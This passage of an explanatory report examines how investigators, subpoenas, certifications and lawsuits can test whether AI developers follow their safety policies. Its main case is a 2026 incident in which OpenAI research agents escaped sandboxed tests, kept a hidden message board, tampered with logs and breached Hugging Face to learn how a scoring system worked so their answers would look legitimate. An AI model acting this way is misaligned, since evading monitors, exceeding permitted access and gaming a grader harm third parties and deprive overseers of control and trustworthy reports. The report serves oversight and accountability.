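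The sales engineer probably falls outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation to the government, but neither law is written to protect someone who goes to a journalist. Embedded evaluators aren't the developer's employees, so they have to rely on their contracts for protection.

Contracts can also keep employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company then released former employees from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

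Non-disparagement agreements make employees' silence weaker evidence of compliance. Suppose ten people know that a developer skipped a test, and each has a 10% chance of speaking up within a year. If they decide independently, all ten stay silent 35% of the time, so a year without a complaint favors compliance by a likelihood ratio of almost 3. If a non-disparagement agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 1%, all ten stay silent 90% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.1.

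### Partial and aggrieved witnesses

People who speak up have usually seen only part of what happened, and they often describe particular events more reliably than totals. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Most of the METR team thought the models themselves were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The two figures measure different things, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An engineer's account of how a particular test failed would deserve much more weight than their estimate of how often tests fail.

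Some witnesses also have a grievance. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He said that his memo to the board about poor security was part of the reason, which OpenAI denied. An outsider can learn something from the memo without knowing why he was dismissed, because it describes security at the company and has a date. Current employees can be biased too, since those with shares lose money if the company gets into trouble.

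Investigators can therefore use testimony first to find records to check. At Theranos, a company that sold blood tests, laboratory worker Erika Cheung wrote to federal regulators in 2015 about specific failures in how the laboratory checked its results. Inspectors visited that month, and the regulator later concluded that the laboratory's problems put patients in immediate jeopardy. Because the inspectors had examined the laboratory themselves, it hardly mattered whether Cheung resented the company. Someone who says "the monitor failed on June 8, and the ticket is in the safeguards queue" likewise gives an investigator a specific claim to check.

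### Signed certifications

Companies can also have senior people testify in advance by signing a certification. Since 2002, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the US to certify its financial reports. An officer who willfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. SB 53 does not require executives to certify that their company follows its safety policies.

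A threat like that doesn't always work. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to be tried under the certification rules. Five former finance chiefs testified against him over an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion, but the jury acquitted him in 2005. It is hard to prove what a chief executive knew, and someone who certifies that "the company complied with its policy in all material respects" can easily claim to have been mistaken.

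A certificate is better evidence if it covers specific facts and the signer knows them first-hand. For M, the head of safeguards could certify the date each of the three safeguards first passed and the file hash of the version that passed. The committee's chair could certify the time of the vote and which reports the members had. The chief executive would sign last, relying on the other two certificates. Many listed companies already collect certificates from junior managers in this way before the top officers sign. The head of safeguards would have to give the date as June 11, falsify it, or refuse to sign, and a refusal would warn everyone further up.

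## Subpoenas, incidents and lawsuits

A developer that volunteers evidence usually knows what is in it before publishing it, and can leave out anything damaging. If the head of safeguards refuses to certify when M's misuse monitor passed, for example, the developer can leave out the certificate. Suppose the developer holds 100 documents about M's release, ten of them damaging. It can publish 20 and avoid all ten, while an investigator who picked 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one of the ten.

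### What a subpoena adds

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. On August 20, 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's Office sent one to OpenAI, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), over an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. It contains 16 requests, many for "all" documents or materials on a subject, and each draft counts as a separate document. OpenAI must supply each file's creation and modification dates, time zone and hash. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. Whoever supervised the search must swear that it was complete, that the documents are genuine and that nobody concealed or altered any.

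M's developer would probably never volunteer an early draft of the June 9 minutes, but a demand like Alabama's would require it to hand over every draft it still had.

Lying to an investigator can also be a crime when lying to the public is not. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in November 2016 about an earlier data breach. Ten days later he learned of another. The FTC had asked Uber about such breaches, but Sullivan concealed the new breach and arranged to pay the hackers $100,000. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022, and he received three years' probation.

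A company can object that a subpoena is too broad, and the state may then have to go to court to enforce it. Investigators can't obtain records that nobody made, and companies can generally withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. Investigators can partly make up for missing records by questioning the people who were there.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on August 26 with a longer technical report.

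In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many training environments, the models' agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it and hacking tests resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' message board.

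The agents soon rebuilt the board. Some that were stuck on a difficult hacking test began looking for help on other companies' systems, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and the company announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

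In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In August it added that its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These admissions hurt OpenAI, so they deserve considerable weight even though the company volunteered them. But OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine. It asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

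Their access allowed the researchers to correct part of OpenAI's account. In July, OpenAI had written that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. The researchers found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. But the warnings in late May and on June 27 came before the period OpenAI had asked the researchers to study. How staff handled those warnings is probably better evidence of whether OpenAI followed its own rules than the attack is.

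### California's subpoena and complaint

In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

In the suit, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. He wants the court to stop the practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in such penalties against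 Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

The California Attorney General makes the allegations "based on information and belief," so the state believes them but has not yet proved them. They include the charge that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." The state offers three main kinds of evidence:

- **Public assurances.** OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments.
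- **The incident.** Agents escaped from such an environment, and OpenAI missed or ignored signs of this for weeks.
- **Other losses of control.** OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

The 80 incidents suggest how much an official investigation can add to what a company publishes. But the number is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI defined losing control and how many tests it ran. Eighty incidents in a thousand tests would be alarming, while 80 in ten million might mean that OpenAI was good at noticing rare failures. Keeping more than 50 of them from the public would break a policy only if that policy promised to disclose them.

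Checking the charge about internal policies also requires knowing which policy, version and clause it refers to. Some of those policies may never have been public, and then only the company's files or staff can show what the policies required.

The state also alleges that OpenAI thwarted the investigation by answering the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is right, the state has few of the records that OpenAI's staff used in their work. Removing the redactions would help only a little, because these are messages OpenAI wrote to outsiders. The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, including sworn interviews with OpenAI's employees and written questions that the company must answer under oath.

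OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which OpenAI pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Most of this concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, so it doesn't address the charge that the company broke its policies beforehand. However, these were statements to the press, not OpenAI's legal defense. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after they receive a complaint to respond, and as of early December there appears to be no public answer from OpenAI and no ruling.

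The two sides already give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August account, OpenAI credits its own alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. The alert's ticket and the messages between the companies should show which account is correct.

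### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents." These include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, if either results in death or bodily injury, according to the law firm O'Melveny. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nothing made public about the attack comes close to harm on that scale.

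The act's remaining condition fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behavior. The agents did tamper with logs of their own actions, and the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be harder to establish, especially since the agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring system.

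Snow's answer concerned only the duty to report. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its safety policy, whether or not anyone gets hurt, so OpenAI could have broken that requirement without having anything to report. Bonta did not bring either of his two claims under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. Under that law, the state can also argue that OpenAI's assurances misled people without having to prove that OpenAI broke any clause of its safety policy.

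### From an incident to a breach

An incident doesn't prove that a developer broke its policy. Suppose all of M's safeguards pass, the committee approves the release, and a customer then finds a new way to use M to attack a hospital. The developer still complied with clause 4. But it broke clause 4 with the unapproved preview on June 3, even if none of the twenty customers did anything harmful.

An incident can still be evidence that a developer broke its policy. Suppose 5% of developers that follow their policies have a serious escape in a given year, compared with 20% of those that don't. An escape is then four times as likely if the developer broke its policy, which raises a 50% suspicion of a breach to 80%. A year without an escape is weaker evidence of compliance, because it is only about 1.2 times as likely if the developer followed its policy. If the policy never required the safeguards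 that would have prevented the escape, the two rates will be nearly the same, and the escape is evidence that the policy was inadequate rather than that the developer broke it.

OpenAI's account shows why this distinction matters. The company wrote that it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. If its policy required only that testing, OpenAI may have complied. Its failure to run its monitors on the hacking tests is more suspicious, but it was a breach only if a policy required monitoring during those tests.

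The table lists four possible breaches and the records that could show whether they happened.

| Possible breach | What the public knows | Records that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI used models internally on a large scale without the required misalignment safeguards | Its reasoning monitors did not run on these tests | A list of internal uses and the monitoring on each, and any earlier decision on whether tests count as deployment |
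| OpenAI kept developing a model that had reached Critical | What the agents did, and how experts interpret it | Dated assessments of the model's abilities, and the list of its training jobs |
| Staff failed to pass on warnings as internal rules required | A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and a tool raised an alert on June 27 | The rules then in force, and tickets showing who got each warning and what they did |
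| OpenAI gave false assurances about its test environment | The agents escaped, and OpenAI says it had tested the environment | The test reports, and what the people who approved each assurance had read |

Several experts inferred the second of these directly from the attack. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI promised to halt development. He acknowledged that the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels," and that the flaws the agents used might not be serious enough. Even if he is right about the level, OpenAI breached its policy only if it continued developing the model when it should have stopped. OpenAI has since deactivated the model that led the attack. The dates of the model's last training jobs would show whether work on it continued after staff had reason to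 think it was Critical.

Johnson also argued that agents able to work for days clearly had long-range autonomy, which weakens the defense OpenAI had used for GPT-5.3-Codex.

In July, OpenAI promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The documents from that review would be especially useful if they include any decisions the advisory group made about the model before the attack.

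### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

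The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with what the company did. It has no special power to enforce safety policies. A subpoena shows only that the agency has questions, so it is not evidence that either company broke a promise.

An FTC case can also make a vague promise easier to enforce. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and accepted an order that required regular outside assessments. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of that order. A similar order against an AI developer could specify which test records it must keep and who may inspect them.

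### The Justice Department's questions

The US Justice Department has long had to decide whether a company's compliance program is real or exists only on paper. Its guidance for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), asks three basic questions:

1. Is the program well designed?
2. Does the company apply it in good faith, with enough resources and authority for the people who run it?
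3. Does it work in practice?

Prosecutors use the answers when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. The guidance doesn't interpret SB 53 or set a standard for AI safety, but its third question fits the case of a developer that has just had an incident. The department says misconduct does not by itself mean a program failed, since no program can prevent everything. It asks whether the company had earlier chances to detect the problem, why it missed them, and what it has changed since.

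OpenAI had at least three such chances: the team's observation in late May, the alert on June 27 and the outage in early July. It has acknowledged that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response." The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board, which suggests information did not reach the people who could act on it. Emails and tickets could show whether this was one person's oversight or OpenAI had no rule for passing on such warnings.

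OpenAI's changes since then are easier to check. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For every such alert since the rule began, an auditor could compare the time it reached staff with the time the activity stopped. That would show whether the rule works in practice, but not whether OpenAI complied with its policies in June.

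### What companies can keep confidential

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied the privilege to employees' answers in an internal investigation led by the company's lawyers. The Court also held that the privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that M's monitor failed on June 9, the state can't demand the lawyer's notes, but it can ask the engineer whether the monitor failed.

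A company can't always keep a review confidential by having a lawyer commission it. After a 2019 theft of customer data from Capital One, the bank's outside lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report on the breach. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and it shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. By the same reasoning, a developer that needs a review to repair its test environment may have to disclose the review, even if its lawyers commissioned it.

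California's Evidence Code forbids courts from drawing any inference from a company's use of a privilege. Outsiders aren't bound by that rule, but they should rarely infer much from a company's use of a privilege, because companies that did nothing wrong also protect their lawyers' advice. They should be more skeptical when a company publishes only the favorable conclusion of a confidential review. In court, a company usually can't rely on part of a privileged review and withhold the rest. A statement that "outside counsel found that we followed our policy" deserves little weight unless readers can see what counsel examined.

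### Whether compulsion makes companies write less

Critics of broad subpoenas worry that companies will respond by writing less down or sending every awkward question through a lawyer. A 2024 ruling against Google is good evidence that this can happen. Judge Amit Mehta, who found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, described how the company had trained employees to avoid certain words and to copy lawyers on sensitive messages. He was "taken aback by the lengths" to which Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail, but did not sanction the company for it.

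Alabama's subpoena could discourage written warnings at OpenAI. Its eighth request is for the name of every employee, officer or agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. As The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out, the request has no date limit. These people are valuable witnesses, but a researcher who expects to be named may raise the next concern in person rather than in writing. Alabama could have asked first for the concerns, with code numbers instead of names, and then requested only the names of people whose testimony it needed.

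The worry applies less to records that software generates. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 agent transcripts, which existed whether or not anyone at OpenAI wanted to write about the incident. Investigators can ask for transcripts, training job lists and monitoring alerts before asking for staff messages.

Lawmakers could require developers to keep those records, which SB 53 does not do. A company that stopped making them would then be breaking the law as well as leaving investigators with less evidence.

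US law protects some candid analysis of aviation accidents without hiding the facts. People suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of accidents as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. For each incident, an AI developer could likewise write a dated timeline that it is willing to show a regulator, and keep its lawyers' advice in a separate document. For the Hugging Face attack, the timeline would list who saw each warning from late May on, what they did about it, and which tests kept running.
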